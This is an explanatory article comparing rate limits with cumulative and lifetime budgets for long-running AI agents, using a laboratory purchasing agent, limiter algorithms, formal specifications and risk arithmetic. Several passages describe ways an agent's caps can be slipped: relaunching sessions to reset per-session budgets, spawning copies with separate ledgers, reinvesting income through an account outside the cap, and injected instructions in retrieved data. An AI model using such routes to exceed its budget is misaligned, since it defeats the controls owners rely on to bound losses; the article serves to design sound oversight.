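# Rate limits and cumulative budgets for AI agents that run for a long time

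## What a rate limit and a cumulative budget each restrict

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal by choosing its own actions, such as searching the web, running code, sending messages or buying things. These actions use money and computing time, so the people who deploy agents usually cap that use in one of two basic ways. A rate limit caps use within each period, say $100 a day, and resets when the period ends. A cumulative budget caps total use from some starting point, say $3,000 for a whole task, and never resets. The choice hardly matters for an agent that works for one afternoon, because an operator can set either cap to stop it at the same point. But the two caps permit very different things when an agent works for months, or stops and later resumes with its notes intact.

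### Agents, runs and sessions

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools as needed and adapt to changing inputs. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, breaks an agent into four parts: a goal, a memory that persists across interactions, an interface to some environment, and a "policy generator", which works out what to do next while the agent is running. In current agents, a large language model makes most of these decisions. Because the steps aren't written beforehand, nobody can predict an agent's spending from its code in the way they can for an ordinary program. This is much of the reason for capping that spending from outside.

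An agent that runs for a long time rarely does so in one unbroken computation, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and a long project soon exceeds that limit. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as saying that long-running agents "must work in discrete sessions, and each new session begins with no memory" of the last. Agents usually deal with this by writing down what they have done and learned in files, which they read at the start of the next session.

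Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that also separates the record of the work from the program doing it. The record, called a session, is an append-only log of everything that has happened. The program, called the harness, calls the model in a loop and passes on the model's requests to use tools. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

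The crash ends a run, meaning one continuous execution from start to stop. It does not end the session, which is the stretch of work that the product treats as one unit. The agent, in the sense of a goal plus accumulated memory, can outlast any number of sessions. Foster points out that such a system may sit idle for long periods while still holding its state, and may start child agents that outlive it, so the usual notions of a program's start and finish fit it badly. This creates a practical difficulty for a cap on a total, because someone has to decide whether to count from the start of the run, the session or the agent.

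### The caps defined

A rate limit of q lets an agent use at most q in each period, called the window, but doesn't cap total use across periods. A cumulative budget of B caps total use from a stated start at B, but doesn't restrict how that use is spread across periods. A lifetime budget is a cumulative budget whose count never resets, even when the agent is restarted or resumed. The ledger is the record of use that software checks against any of these caps.

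A rate limit and a cumulative budget can be written in nearly the same notation. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, sets out how web servers can tell clients about their limits. A policy in the draft consists of a quota and, optionally, a time window, such as 100 requests per 60 seconds. One example shows 999 requests available with no window, which describes a cumulative budget, although the draft lets the server change the available quota at any time.

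An allowance that renews every month is a rate limit with a long window, though most people would call it a budget. The monthly "spend cap" in Anthropic's *Rate limits* is an example, because access resumes on the first of the next month. Foster uses "budget" differently, for a constraint that the agent reasons about and may negotiate, as opposed to a limit that the operating system imposes. A cumulative budget can be either kind of restriction. For example, a payment company can enforce one on an agent whose instructions don't include it.

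A per-session budget is cumulative within each session but can act like a rate limit across sessions. Suppose an operator allows $50 per session. Once the agent has spent $50, it cannot spend more in that session, however long it waits. The next session starts with a new $50, so an agent that opens one session every morning can spend $50 a day for as long as it is kept running, as it could under a rate limit of $50 a day. However, the allowance resets when a session opens, not after a set time as with an ordinary rate limit. If the agent can open sessions at will, or if a script relaunches it after every failure, there is no minimum time between resets, and the agent could spend $1,000 in an hour by running twenty sessions.

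Something similar happens if each copy of an agent has its own ledger and the agent can make more copies. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose a refilling budget for the access permissions an agent holds. They attach it to the owner's chain of credentials, so sub-agents draw on their parent's budget instead of getting their own. A lifetime budget needs the same arrangement, plus a ledger that survives every restart.

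### How a rate limiter decides

A rate limiter is software that checks each request against a record of past usage, then admits or refuses it. The programming blog dotat.at (2026) sorts the common designs into those that reset the quota at a predictable time, those that log activity within a sliding window, and a family that includes the token bucket.

A fixed-window limiter's ledger is a single counter. When a request arrives, the limiter resets the counter to zero and opens a new window if the current one has ended. If there is room under the limit, it then adds the request to the counter and admits it. Otherwise, it refuses the request. Without the reset, this procedure is a cumulative budget.

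The reset also lets a client send up to twice the limit in a short burst. The documentation of PyCurb, a software library, describes a limit of 100 requests a minute with windows that start on the minute. A client sends 100 requests at 59.999 seconds and another 100 at 60.001 seconds. Each window contains only 100, so the limiter admits all 200 within about two milliseconds. Some software starts the window at the first request instead, which makes the worst case very slightly better. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the guide to another library called limits, gives an example with a limit of ten requests a minute, where a request at 00:00:45 opens a window that lasts until 00:01:45. The client has already used one request to open the window, so it can send nine more at 00:01:44 and ten at 00:01:45, a total of nineteen in about a second.

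**Sliding window.** The limiter applies the limit to the period ending at the present moment, and the exact version stores the time of every request it admits. With a limit of ten a minute, it checks the tenth most recent entry and refuses a new request if that entry is less than a minute old, so no 60-second stretch can contain more than ten admitted requests. The same guide gives the example of a client that sends one request at 00:00:10, two at 00:00:20, four at 00:00:30 and three at 00:00:50, all of which the limiter admits. At 00:01:11 the oldest is 61 seconds old, so the limiter admits an eleventh. One second later, the tenth most recent entry dates from 00:00:20, only 52 seconds earlier, so the limiter refuses the next request.

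An exact log of requests takes up storage. Desgats's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* explains why the network company Cloudflare instead uses an approximation with two counters, one for the current period and one for the previous period. Suppose the limit is 50 requests a minute, and there were 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. The last 60 seconds include all of the 18 and, if the earlier requests came evenly, three quarters of the 42. That makes 31.5 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit. In a check on 400 million requests, the method wrongly admitted or refused 0.003% of them. The log for an agent that makes a few dozen purchases a day is small enough that its operator can keep the exact record.

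A **token bucket** keeps a balance of permission units called tokens, which are unrelated to the text tokens a language model processes. The bucket holds at most b tokens and refills at rate r. When a request that needs c tokens arrives, the limiter adds r times the time elapsed since the last update, capping the balance at b. If the balance is at least c, the limiter subtracts c and admits the request.

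Some implementations refill the bucket in steps. In *Rate limiting middleware in ASP.NET Core*, Microsoft's documentation for a web framework, Kahbazi, Balliauw and Anderson give the example of a bucket that holds at most 100 tokens and gains up to 20 every ten seconds. It starts with 80 tokens, requests take 10, and the refill brings it to 90. In the next period requests take 5, leaving 85, and the refill adds only 15 because the bucket is then full. A client that makes few requests can therefore save up tokens, but never more than the bucket's capacity b. Over any time T, the bucket admits at most b + rT, the most it can hold at the start plus what is added at rate r.

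A refusal is temporary under any of these designs. Kahbazi and colleagues note that all three can estimate when more permits will arrive and send the client a wait time. A cumulative budget cannot provide a wait time.

A rate limit with a long window also allows bursts. Polli and colleagues warn that a client may, by chance or on purpose, use most of the quota in a much shorter interval, and they suggest adding a second limit with a short window. In one of their examples, a server allows 5,000 units a day and 1,000 an hour. A client that has used 4,900 units in the first 14 hours has only 100 left for the remaining ten hours, even though the hourly limit alone would allow 1,000 an hour. The daily limit caps total use for a day, as a cumulative budget does for a whole task, but it then resets.

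### The purchasing agent

An agent that buys supplies for a small laboratory might read the stock list, compare suppliers and place orders on a payment card without asking anyone. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes virtual cards with spending limits that a business can give to an agent. The spending limit intervals listed in HexDocs' *Stripe.Resources.Issuing.Card.SpendingControls.SpendingLimits* include "daily" and "all_time".

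The laboratory's owner is choosing between a cap of $100 per calendar day and a lifetime budget of $3,000 that doesn't renew. By the end of day n, the daily cap allows total spending of up to 100 × n dollars, while the budget allows up to $3,000. The two limits are equal on day 30.

Before then the budget permits the larger burst. If the agent misreads a quantity on the first morning, or a fraudulent web page tricks it, the whole $3,000 can go before lunch. Under the daily cap the same mistake costs $100, or $200 if the orders fall on either side of midnight. The design of the limiter matters at this scale:

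| Cap | Most the agent can spend in a few minutes | Most in any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per calendar day (fixed window) | $200, across midnight | $200 |
| $100 per last 24 hours (sliding window) | $100 | $100 |
| Token bucket, b = $100, r = $100 a day | about $100 | $200 |
| $3,000 lifetime budget | $3,000 | $3,000 |

After day 30, the budget becomes the tighter limit. The daily cap allows a total of $3,100 by day 31 and another $100 each day the agent keeps running, while the budget still allows only $3,000 in total. This holds only if the owner's software keeps a single running count of spending. If it restarts the count with each weekly session, the budget becomes a cap of $3,000 a week, far looser than the $700 a week the daily cap allows. In practice, spending can exceed either limit because, as Stripe notes in its guidance on spending controls, tips and fees can arrive after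 a purchase.

The two caps also restrict different kinds of work. Under the daily cap, the agent can never buy a $500 instrument unless the seller accepts instalments. Spending nothing for ten days beforehand does not help, because unspent allowance expires at midnight. The budget allows the purchase on any day, as long as enough money remains. An agent that needs $40 a day never reaches the daily cap, but it exhausts the budget after 75 days, even if the laboratory still needs supplies.

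To choose between the caps, we therefore need to know what each one bounds over time and how much useful work each one prevents. We can work out much of the first mathematically, provided the ledger is accurate. The rest of the evidence comes from controlled experiments, documented product behaviour, reports of agents overspending, and fields such as radiation protection and data privacy, which have long used both kinds of limit.

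## Theory: how totals grow under each cap

Under a rate limit, an agent's total use can keep growing for as long as the agent runs. Simple algebra shows how fast, but whether the growing total does any harm is harder to determine, because that depends on whether the effects of the agent's purchases and actions last, fade or multiply.

### The token-bucket bound

A token bucket can admit no more than its opening balance, which is at most its capacity b, plus what the refill adds at rate r. If A(s, t) is the agent's use between times s and t, then

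A(s, t) ≤ b + r(t − s)

Jiang (2026), in *On Traffic Characterization in Time-Sensitive Networking and Deterministic Networking*, credits the network theorist Cruz with the first study of this bound. The bound holds between any two moments of a run, and an agent can reach it by starting with a full bucket and spending each token as it arrives. With b = $100 and r = $100 a day, the agent can spend $36,600 in a year and $365,100 in ten years, and the total keeps growing without limit as the run continues.

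A lifetime budget of B works like a bucket that starts with B units and never refills. The refill rate r is zero, so the limit doesn't grow with time, and A(0, t) ≤ B at every t.

Limits with windows obey the same kind of bound as token buckets. Suppose a sliding window of length T admits at most N units. We can cover the stretch from s to t with at most (t − s)/T + 1 windows laid end to end. Each contains at most N units, so, as Jiang shows, the limit implies a burst of N and a rate of N/T. A fixed window is slightly looser because a stretch of time can overlap part of a calendar day at each end. This raises the burst term to 2N, which explains the $200 across midnight. The design of the limiter changes only this constant and not the slope of $100 a day, so the difference is trivial over a year.

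*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, shows that a sender that falls behind the steady line rt can never catch up. From then on, its total can rise at most b above a new line with slope r, drawn through the point it had fallen to. If the laboratory's purchasing agent does nothing for 60 days, it can spend at most $30,600 by day 365, not $36,600. Under a lifetime budget, idle time does not reduce the total an agent can spend.

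When several agents each have their own limiter, their bounds add up. Ten copies of the purchasing agent, each with a $100 bucket, can together spend $1,000 at once and another $1,000 a day. According to the textbook chapter, the full combined burst occurs only if all the individual bursts coincide. That might well happen if all the copies misread the same price list. Ten separate lifetime budgets of $3,000 allow $30,000 in total, which is still a fixed sum if the number of copies is fixed.

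An operator can also apply both caps to the same spending. The total by time t is then at most the smaller of b + rt and B. Running both checks takes little extra work because they can use the same purchase records. The rate limit prevents ruinous spending in the first few hours, and the cumulative budget prevents slow spending from adding up indefinitely.

### How long a harmful total takes

Suppose that spending does serious harm once the total reaches H, and that H is larger than b. Rearranging the bound gives the earliest time at which a rate-limited agent can get there:

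t = (H − b)/r

For H = $10,000 and the $100 bucket, this is 99 days. An agent with a lifetime budget of $3,000 can never reach $10,000, but one with a lifetime budget of $10,000 can reach it on the first morning.

A rate limit gives people time to notice a problem, but how much this helps depends on how quickly they act. If a fault can continue for at most L days before someone stops the agent, the loss is at most b + rL. If the laboratory's owner reads the card statement every 30 days and takes up to five more days to respond, L is 35 and the loss can reach $3,600. An owner who could bear a loss of only $2,000 would need to lower r to about $54 a day or read the statement more often. If nobody reads the statement, L and the loss have no upper limit.

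The warning can also easily be shorter than 99 days. Ten copies of the agent could together reach $10,000 in nine days. If H counts all spending, legitimate purchases shorten the warning too. After $8,000 of legitimate purchases, a fault that starts with a full bucket can take the total to $10,000 in 19 days. Lowering the rate lengthens the wait, but at any rate above zero the total can still eventually reach $10,000.

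### Small steps that add up

Operators often cap individual actions as well as the total for a period, for example by requiring approval for any purchase above $100. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a check can miss a large total. In its example, a purchasing agent may spend no more than $100 on one item without approval and no more than $250 in a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90. Each passes the $100 check, but the $270 total breaks the daily limit.

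They argue that a better single-step check would not help. The third $90 purchase can be identical to the first, with the same item, seller and price, so a check that examines only the current purchase must treat both the same way. Yet the policy permits the first and forbids the third because of the day's earlier purchases. The system therefore needs to keep a running total of the day's spending and compare it with the limit before each new purchase.

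If the owner knew that the agent would never make more than three purchases a day, an $83 cap on each purchase would keep the day's total below $250 without a running total. But the cap would block a single $90 purchase even if the agent bought little else that day, and it would no longer guarantee the limit if the agent made a fourth purchase. Kurady and colleagues' argument holds for any check that must allow everything the policy permits.

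Harmful totals can build up without anyone trying to evade the limit. Kurady and colleagues focus on ordinary work by components that each do their job correctly, though they also cite a legal precedent for the deliberate version, the US ban on splitting up transactions to avoid reporting requirements. Their cases are constructed, not observed, and they leave validation of their proposed detector to future work. The central argument is logical and doesn't need an observed case, but it doesn't establish how often agents build up harmful totals in this way.

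The same reasoning applies to days as to purchases. An agent that spends $240 a day complies with a $250 daily limit every day of the year and spends $87,600. A ledger that resets at midnight records only the current day's spending, so no check against it can enforce an annual or lifetime total. A rate limit permits this slow accumulation by design. Kurady and colleagues propose a principle that would rule it out: no component should judge compliance from a windowed record when the policy concerns the whole history.

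Even a complete running total can fail if software checks it at the wrong moment. In one invented example, an insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The check runs when the file shows $210,000. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, but the software doesn't repeat the check, and the insurer issues an automatic quote on an account with $285,000 in losses. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake if its software checked the quoted price against the remaining budget before the seller added freight charges.

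Simultaneous requests cause a related failure. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent nine of its ten credits for the day. Two agents each ask to transfer one credit. The software checks both requests before it records either transfer, so both pass, and the team spends eleven. Waiting for human approval lengthens the gap between check and transfer from milliseconds to hours. The software can prevent the overspending by reserving the credits when a request arrives, or by checking the total again immediately before the transfer. In a scripted procurement test without a language model, Peng and Wu's prototype avoided such violations, while two existing governance tools, as configured for the test, allowed them.

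If up to k requests of size c can pass against the same reading of the ledger, the total can exceed the cap by up to (k − 1)c. Under a lifetime budget, this can happen only once, because every later request is refused. Under a daily limit, it can happen every day, so the excess accumulates along with the permitted spending.

### When the stock fades or grows

So far the total has meant everything the agent has ever used. What matters to the laboratory may instead be the stock, meaning whatever remains of those purchases or their effects at a given moment. If the agent adds u dollars' worth on day n and the existing stock shrinks by a fraction δ each day, then

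Sₙ = (1 − δ)Sₙ₋₁ + u

For a stock that grows, 1 + g replaces 1 − δ. The figures below assume that the rate-limited agent spends its full $100 at the end of each day and the agent with the lifetime budget spends all $3,000 on the first morning.

| Daily change in the stock | $100 a day, after 365 days | $3,000 lifetime budget, after 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | $36,500 | $3,000 |
| 5% lost | $2,000 | almost nothing |
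| 1% gained | about $368,000 | about $113,000 |

**No change.** Money paid in non-refundable fees is an example. The stock equals the total ever spent, so after a year the daily cap permits about twelve times as much as the budget, and the ratio keeps rising.

**Decay.** Suppose the agent buys $100 of chemicals a day, and 5% of the remaining stock expires or gets used up each day. The stock rises to $603 after a week and $1,571 after 30 days, then levels off at r/δ = $2,000, however long the agent runs, because the daily loss there (5% of $2,000) equals the daily purchase.

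The lifetime budget allows a stock of $3,000 worth of chemicals on the first morning, 50% more than the rate-limited agent can ever accumulate, and the stock takes eight days to fall below $2,000. After three months the laboratory has about $30 worth of chemicals and no money to buy more. If the danger lies in having too many chemicals on the premises at once, the rate limit is safer, and it also lets the work continue.

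Suppose the agent buys computing time, rents it out at a profit and spends the income on more computing time through an account that the card limit doesn't cover. If its stock of computing time grows 1% a day, it doubles about every 70 days. The $36,500 of permitted purchases grows to about $368,000 by the end of the year.

The $3,000 becomes about $113,000, although the agent never breaks its budget. Making it spend the $3,000 at $100 a day over the first 30 days barely helps, since the stock still reaches about $97,500. A lifetime budget on inputs does not bound a stock that grows by itself. To bound it, the owner has to cap the stock directly, say by limiting the value of everything the agent holds, or bring the reinvested income into the same ledger so that it counts as spending. (Whether an agent would choose to wait for such growth is a separate question.)

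Growth also changes what the owner gains by noticing the harm and stopping the agent. If the stock fades, stopping the agent undoes the harm within weeks, and if it lasts without growing, stopping the agent prevents further harm. But a growing stock can reach a size where its own growth adds more than the agent's purchases do. On about day 70 the stock passes $10,000, and from then on its growth adds more than $100 a day. If the owner blocks the card that day, the stock still reaches about $190,000 by the end of the year. The formula (H − b)/r gives the wrong deadline in this case because it includes only what the agent adds.

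### Harm from flow and harm from stock

Climate scientists make the same distinction between greenhouse gases. Frame (2018), in *Why methane should be treated differently compared to long lived greenhouse gases*, calls carbon dioxide a "stock pollutant" because it stays in the air for centuries and builds up as long as emissions continue. Methane is a "flow pollutant" because it disappears much sooner, so steady emissions produce a roughly steady concentration.

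*Demonstrating GWP** (Lynch, Cain and colleagues, 2020) compared methane and carbon dioxide in a simple climate model. One run added 4 million tonnes of methane a year for 200 years, and a separate run added the amount of carbon dioxide that the standard conversion treats as equivalent. The extra methane levelled off after a few decades. Its average lifetime in the model was 12 years, so r/δ predicts a plateau of roughly 48 million tonnes. Carbon dioxide kept accumulating, and the warming it caused rose approximately in line with total emissions. In another run, emissions continued for 50 years and then fell to zero over the next 50. Much of the recent warming from methane reversed, while the warming from carbon dioxide stayed.

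These results don't directly concern AI agents, but the arithmetic is the same as for the laboratory's chemicals and fees. It suggests using a rate limit when harm depends on how fast an agent acts, and a cumulative budget when harm depends on the total. A rate limit is enough for an agent's load on a supplier's website or its daily messages to a busy colleague, because these do harm only while they last. Money spent, files deleted without a backup and private records disclosed are still lost the next day, so they need a cumulative budget that survives restarts. Radiation dose in a medical setting needs one too. Risk can also accumulate when each action carries a small chance of disaster.

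Whether a harm behaves like a stock or a flow depends on the time horizon. Lynch and colleagues similarly note that whether a gas counts as short-lived depends on the period under study. The laboratory's chemicals behave like a flow over a year, but decay makes little difference in the first week, when the stock reaches $603, compared with $700 if nothing had expired. An owner worried about what the agent could build up in a few days should therefore treat the chemicals as a stock. Some harms behave partly like a stock and partly like a flow. Even when methane emissions are constant, the climate keeps warming slowly for centuries as it adjusts. The formula that Lynch and colleagues use therefore gives most of the weight to changes in the emission rate and a small weight to the emissions themselves.

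A single cap on a mixed total can hide how much of the total is long-lived. Allen, Peters and colleagues (2022) point out in *Indicate separate contributions of long-lived and short-lived greenhouse gases in emission targets* that most climate targets convert every gas into one combined figure. Two countries could report the same figure but cause different amounts of warming because their shares of long-lived gases differ. Allen and colleagues ask governments and companies to state the long-lived and short-lived parts separately, which is enough to estimate the effect on temperature.

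A cap in dollars has the same weakness. Under a limit of $100 a day, the laboratory's agent might spend the money on web searches, which have little lasting effect, or on non-refundable deposits, and the ledger would show $100 either way. With separate ledgers, the owner could set a search budget that renews every morning and a fixed total for all deposits.

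## Theory: specifications for runs that end and runs that do not

The laboratory's owner wants the purchasing agent never to overspend and to keep the laboratory supplied. Whether any agent can do both depends on the cap. Computer scientists settle such questions with a formal specification, a mathematical statement of which behaviours of a program are acceptable. If no possible behaviour meets the specification, engineers cannot build a program that does.

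### What must never happen and what must keep happening

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) reduced the usual notions of a program's correctness to two. Invariance means that a condition holds throughout the program's execution. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another follows sooner or later. Pnueli complained that earlier work had mostly considered programs with a distinct beginning and end. An operating system isn't supposed to halt, and it behaves correctly if it answers every request. An agent that keeps a laboratory stocked is also meant to run indefinitely.

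*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the now standard definitions. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a program that stops as repeating its last state forever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its possible executions are in the set.

A **safety property** forbids some "bad thing". An execution that violates it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair the violation. A **liveness property** requires some "good thing" to happen eventually, such as an answer to every request. No finite stretch of execution can violate it, because the good thing might still happen. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

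Both caps are safety properties. If an agent exceeds a lifetime budget of $3,000 or a limit of $100 a day, a specific purchase first took its spending over the cap. The daily allowance resets at midnight, but the reset doesn't undo the violation. Software can therefore enforce either cap by refusing any purchase that would exceed it.

However, an agent that never buys anything also obeys both caps. "Keep the laboratory supplied" is a liveness property, and the owner has to specify it separately.

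### Why a lifetime budget ends the service

Suppose every task costs at least c, where c is greater than zero. After n tasks the agent has spent at least nc. A lifetime budget of B requires nc ≤ B, so

n ≤ B/c

With $3,000 and tasks that cost at least $10 each, the agent can complete at most 300 tasks. "Keep completing tasks forever" requires infinitely many, so no execution can satisfy both this requirement and the budget. A more capable agent or slower spending would not change this.

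We can also make this argument with a method Pnueli describes for proving eventualities (claims that something must eventually happen). The method is to find a whole number that falls at every step and can't go below zero. Here the number is how many more $10 tasks the remaining money could buy. It starts at 300 and falls by at least one with each task, so the work must eventually end.

A rate limit avoids this conflict, since $100 a day pays for ten tasks a day indefinitely. But a liveness property includes no deadline. Suppose twelve requests arrive each day and the agent handles ten, in order of arrival. The agent meets the specification because it serves every request eventually, but the queue grows by two a day. A request that arrives on day 100 waits about 20 days, and one that arrives on day 1,000 waits about 200. Pnueli set aside the question of how soon a system responds as a separate,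 quantitative matter, but an agent's owner has to consider it.

The proof's premises sometimes fail. If the first task cost $1,500 and each later task cost half as much as the one before, an endless series of tasks would cost $3,000 in total. Real prices usually have a floor, though risk may not, as we will see. Demand may also be finite. If the laboratory will only ever make 200 requests at $10 each, a $3,000 budget covers them all. And if the ledger subtracts refunds or income from spending, the agent can keep working as long as it keeps earning, because the budget then caps its net spending but not its total purchases.

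### Requirements for a run that ends

*Time to Reason* (2026) notes that planning researchers usually reason about runs that are finite but have no fixed maximum length. Requirements written for endless services don't always carry over to such runs. Temporal logic, the notation Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs, has operators for "always" and "eventually". De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* showed that combinations of the two can change meaning when a run has a last step.

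In an endless run, "always, eventually a delivery" means that deliveries never cease. In a finite run, it means only that there is a delivery at the last step. The requirement must hold at that step, when no later steps remain, and a delivery there also satisfies it at every earlier step. In a 30-day run, an agent that does nothing for 29 days and delivers one box on day 30 therefore meets the requirement.

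The conditional requirement "whenever a request arrives, a delivery follows before the end" still has an interesting meaning on finite runs, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out. To meet it, an agent with a lifetime budget must stop accepting new requests while it still has enough money to fill the ones it has accepted. With fifteen open orders at $10 each, the agent has to hold back $150.

Some requirements can only be stated for an endless run. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) builds these from statements about finite beginnings of the run. The lifetime budget becomes "in every finite beginning, the total is at most $3,000", and continued service becomes "infinitely many finite beginnings end with a completed task". If each task costs at least $10, the budget allows at most 300 completed tasks, so no run can meet both conditions.

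### Four ways to constrain cost

The specifications so far either hold or fail. Researchers often use a Markov decision process to study how much useful work an agent can do within a cap. In this model, the agent repeatedly observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A constrained Markov decision process also gives each action a cost and places some limit on the costs.

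Commonly used limits offer very different protection. The table's two middle columns assume a spending plan with no randomness, and the last column shows whether the limit applies to each run or only to the average over possible runs.

| Constraint | Most on the first day | Most in total, ever | Holds in every run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average of $100 a day | no limit | no limit | no |
| Discounted budget of $10,000, factor 0.99 | $10,000 | no limit | no |
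| Expected total of $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | no |
| Anytime budget of $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | yes |

*Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Saldi, 2018) defines the **long-run average** cost as the expected cost per step over T steps, as T grows without limit. If an agent spends $1 million on the first day and $100 on every day after that, its average daily spending after T days is 100 + 999,900/T dollars. This is still $374 after ten years and $127 after a century, but it tends to $100, so the plan complies with a long-run average limit of $100 a day.

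Any finite burst is acceptable for the same reason. If we apply the constraint to a single run, no finite record can prove a violation, since a long enough quiet period would bring the average back down. The constraint is therefore a liveness property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, and software can't enforce it by refusing the purchase that violates it, because no single purchase does. A rate limit is stronger, because spending at most $100 every day guarantees an average of at most $100 a day, while that average still allows spending above $100 on some days.

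**Discounted cost.** Here the cost incurred t days from the start counts only βᵗ times its size, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.99, spending $100 a day forever has a discounted cost of

100 + 99 + 98.01 + … = 100/(1 − 0.99) = $10,000

A discounted budget of $10,000 therefore puts no limit on total spending. (Saldi multiplies the discounted sum by 1 − β, so the same limit appears as $100, which equals the steady daily spending it allows.) The constraint also loosens the longer the agent waits to spend. A dollar spent 365 days from the start counts as about 2.6 cents, so an agent that had spent nothing until then could spend about $392,000 in one day. Discounting makes sense for a bill that is cheaper to pay later, but it makes little sense for a leak of private records, which would be just as harmful next year.

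**Expected total.** Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Constrained total undiscounted continuous-time Markov decision processes*, limit the expected total cost over unlimited time, without discounting later costs. They suggest epidemiology as one application, where planners might want to minimise the total time that a disease is endemic and have no obvious financial reason to discount it. They considered the undiscounted theory underdeveloped, partly because discounting makes the mathematics easier. Without discounting, some quantities can be infinite, and a standard reduction to a simpler problem can fail.

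An expected total can hide a large loss. A policy with a 90% chance of spending nothing and a 10% chance of spending $30,000 has an expected total of $3,000.

**Anytime constraint.** McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the running total to stay within B at every moment, with probability one. Their example is a car, which can't run on expected or future fuel. They allow negative costs, to represent refuelling, so the constraint is stricter than a cap on the final total. An agent that spends $5,000 and later receives a $2,500 refund finishes with a total of $2,500, but it has still broken an anytime budget of $3,000. Of the four constraints, only this one matches a lifetime budget, provided the count never resets.

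### Planning with a running total

Software can enforce an anytime budget with one comparison per purchase. Deciding what to buy within the budget is harder. McMahan and Zhu prove that policies that ignore the cost so far can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

To see why, suppose the laboratory's agent has $3,000 and must first pay a delivery bill that is equally likely to be $1,000 or $2,000. It can then buy a $2,000 instrument. An agent that checks its balance buys the instrument whenever the bill was $1,000. An agent that doesn't check can be sure of staying within the budget only if it never buys the instrument. The second agent's loss grows with the instrument's value, which has no upper limit.

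Older methods, which limit the expected cost or keep the actual cost within a limit with high probability, can also produce policies that exceed an anytime budget by any amount. Lowering the budget to leave a margin can keep spending within the original budget, but McMahan and Zhu show that the resulting policy can again be arbitrarily poor. Even a small price increase can matter. If the agent has $2,000 left and the instrument's price rises to $2,001, the agent can't buy it and loses all of its value.

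Finding the best policy is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. McMahan and Zhu prove this by showing that the problem includes the knapsack problem, in which we choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. At each step, the agent takes or leaves one item, and taking it uses up an amount of the budget equal to its weight. With two or more budgets, such as money and computing time, even finding a policy that obeys them all is NP-hard.

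These results concern the worst case, and McMahan and Zhu found two ways around them:

- **Coarse costs.** The agent doesn't need to remember every past purchase, because the running total contains all the information about past costs that it needs. It can therefore treat the pair of current state and total as a new, larger state and use ordinary planning methods. This is efficient if there are few possible totals. A $3,000 budget counted in whole dollars has only 3,001 of them.
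- **A small overrun.** If the budget can stretch slightly, the agent can round each cost down to a multiple of some small unit. It then finds a policy at least as valuable as the best one for the original budget, while the true total exceeds the budget by no more than a chosen amount. This is efficient as long as single costs aren't enormous compared with the budget or the size of the problem.

An agent that must never overrun can apply the rounding method to a slightly smaller budget, but this may lose a lot of value. On randomly generated knapsack problems the loss was small. Even in the worst trials, the strict version achieved values similar to those of the version that can overrun, which implies that it was close to optimal. The exact method took about a minute with only 15 steps, while the rounding method handled 100 steps in two seconds. The hardness result is therefore a weak reason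 to avoid lifetime budgets, at least when only money is counted, and a better reason to let the agent see its remaining balance.

### Risk adds up in the same way

An owner can budget for the chance of a disaster as well as for money. If an agent has an independent probability p of causing a serious failure each day, the probability of at least one failure in n days is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the daily risk p is 1 in 10,000, the cumulative risk is about 3.6% after a year, 31% after ten years and 97% after a century. A cap on the daily risk is a rate limit, and it allows the cumulative risk to approach 100% as the run continues.

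A lifetime risk budget limits the sum of an agent's daily probabilities of failure. If the sum never exceeds 1%, the probability that the agent ever fails is at most 1%, whether or not the failures are independent. At a daily probability of 1 in 10,000, the agent reaches this limit in 100 days.

Measuring risk per action can hide harm even within a single task. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) prove this in *G-CARB* with a simple example. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and the last step has a 20% chance of leaking private data. The rate of harmful steps is 2% in a run with a leak and zero in a run without one. A rule that allows a rate of up to 2% would therefore accept every run, even though one in five leaks data. Adding harmless steps would lower the rate further without preventing any leaks.

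Yu and colleagues also tested this on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does ordinary office-style tasks while an attacker's instructions may appear in the information it retrieves. They had 984 runs from each of two language models. A gate gave each proposed action a risk score and stopped the run before the first action that scored above a threshold. They chose the threshold from one half of the runs and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 200 random splits. One version of the gate aimed to keep the harmful-step rate below a limit:

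| Model | Limit on harmful-step rate | Harmful-step rate | Runs with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% |

In all four cases, the step rate was within the limit but the share of runs with harm was above it. In three of them, that share was as high as with no gate.

The gate proposed by Yu and colleagues instead keeps a ledger of harm over the whole run. Harmful events stay on the ledger, and the threshold limits the share of runs with any such event. With this gate, the average share of harmful runs stayed below the limit. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the step-based gate received only the current proposal while the ledger-based gate also received earlier records. They also had no independent check on the events recorded as harmful. These limitations don't affect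 the dilution, which follows from the arithmetic.

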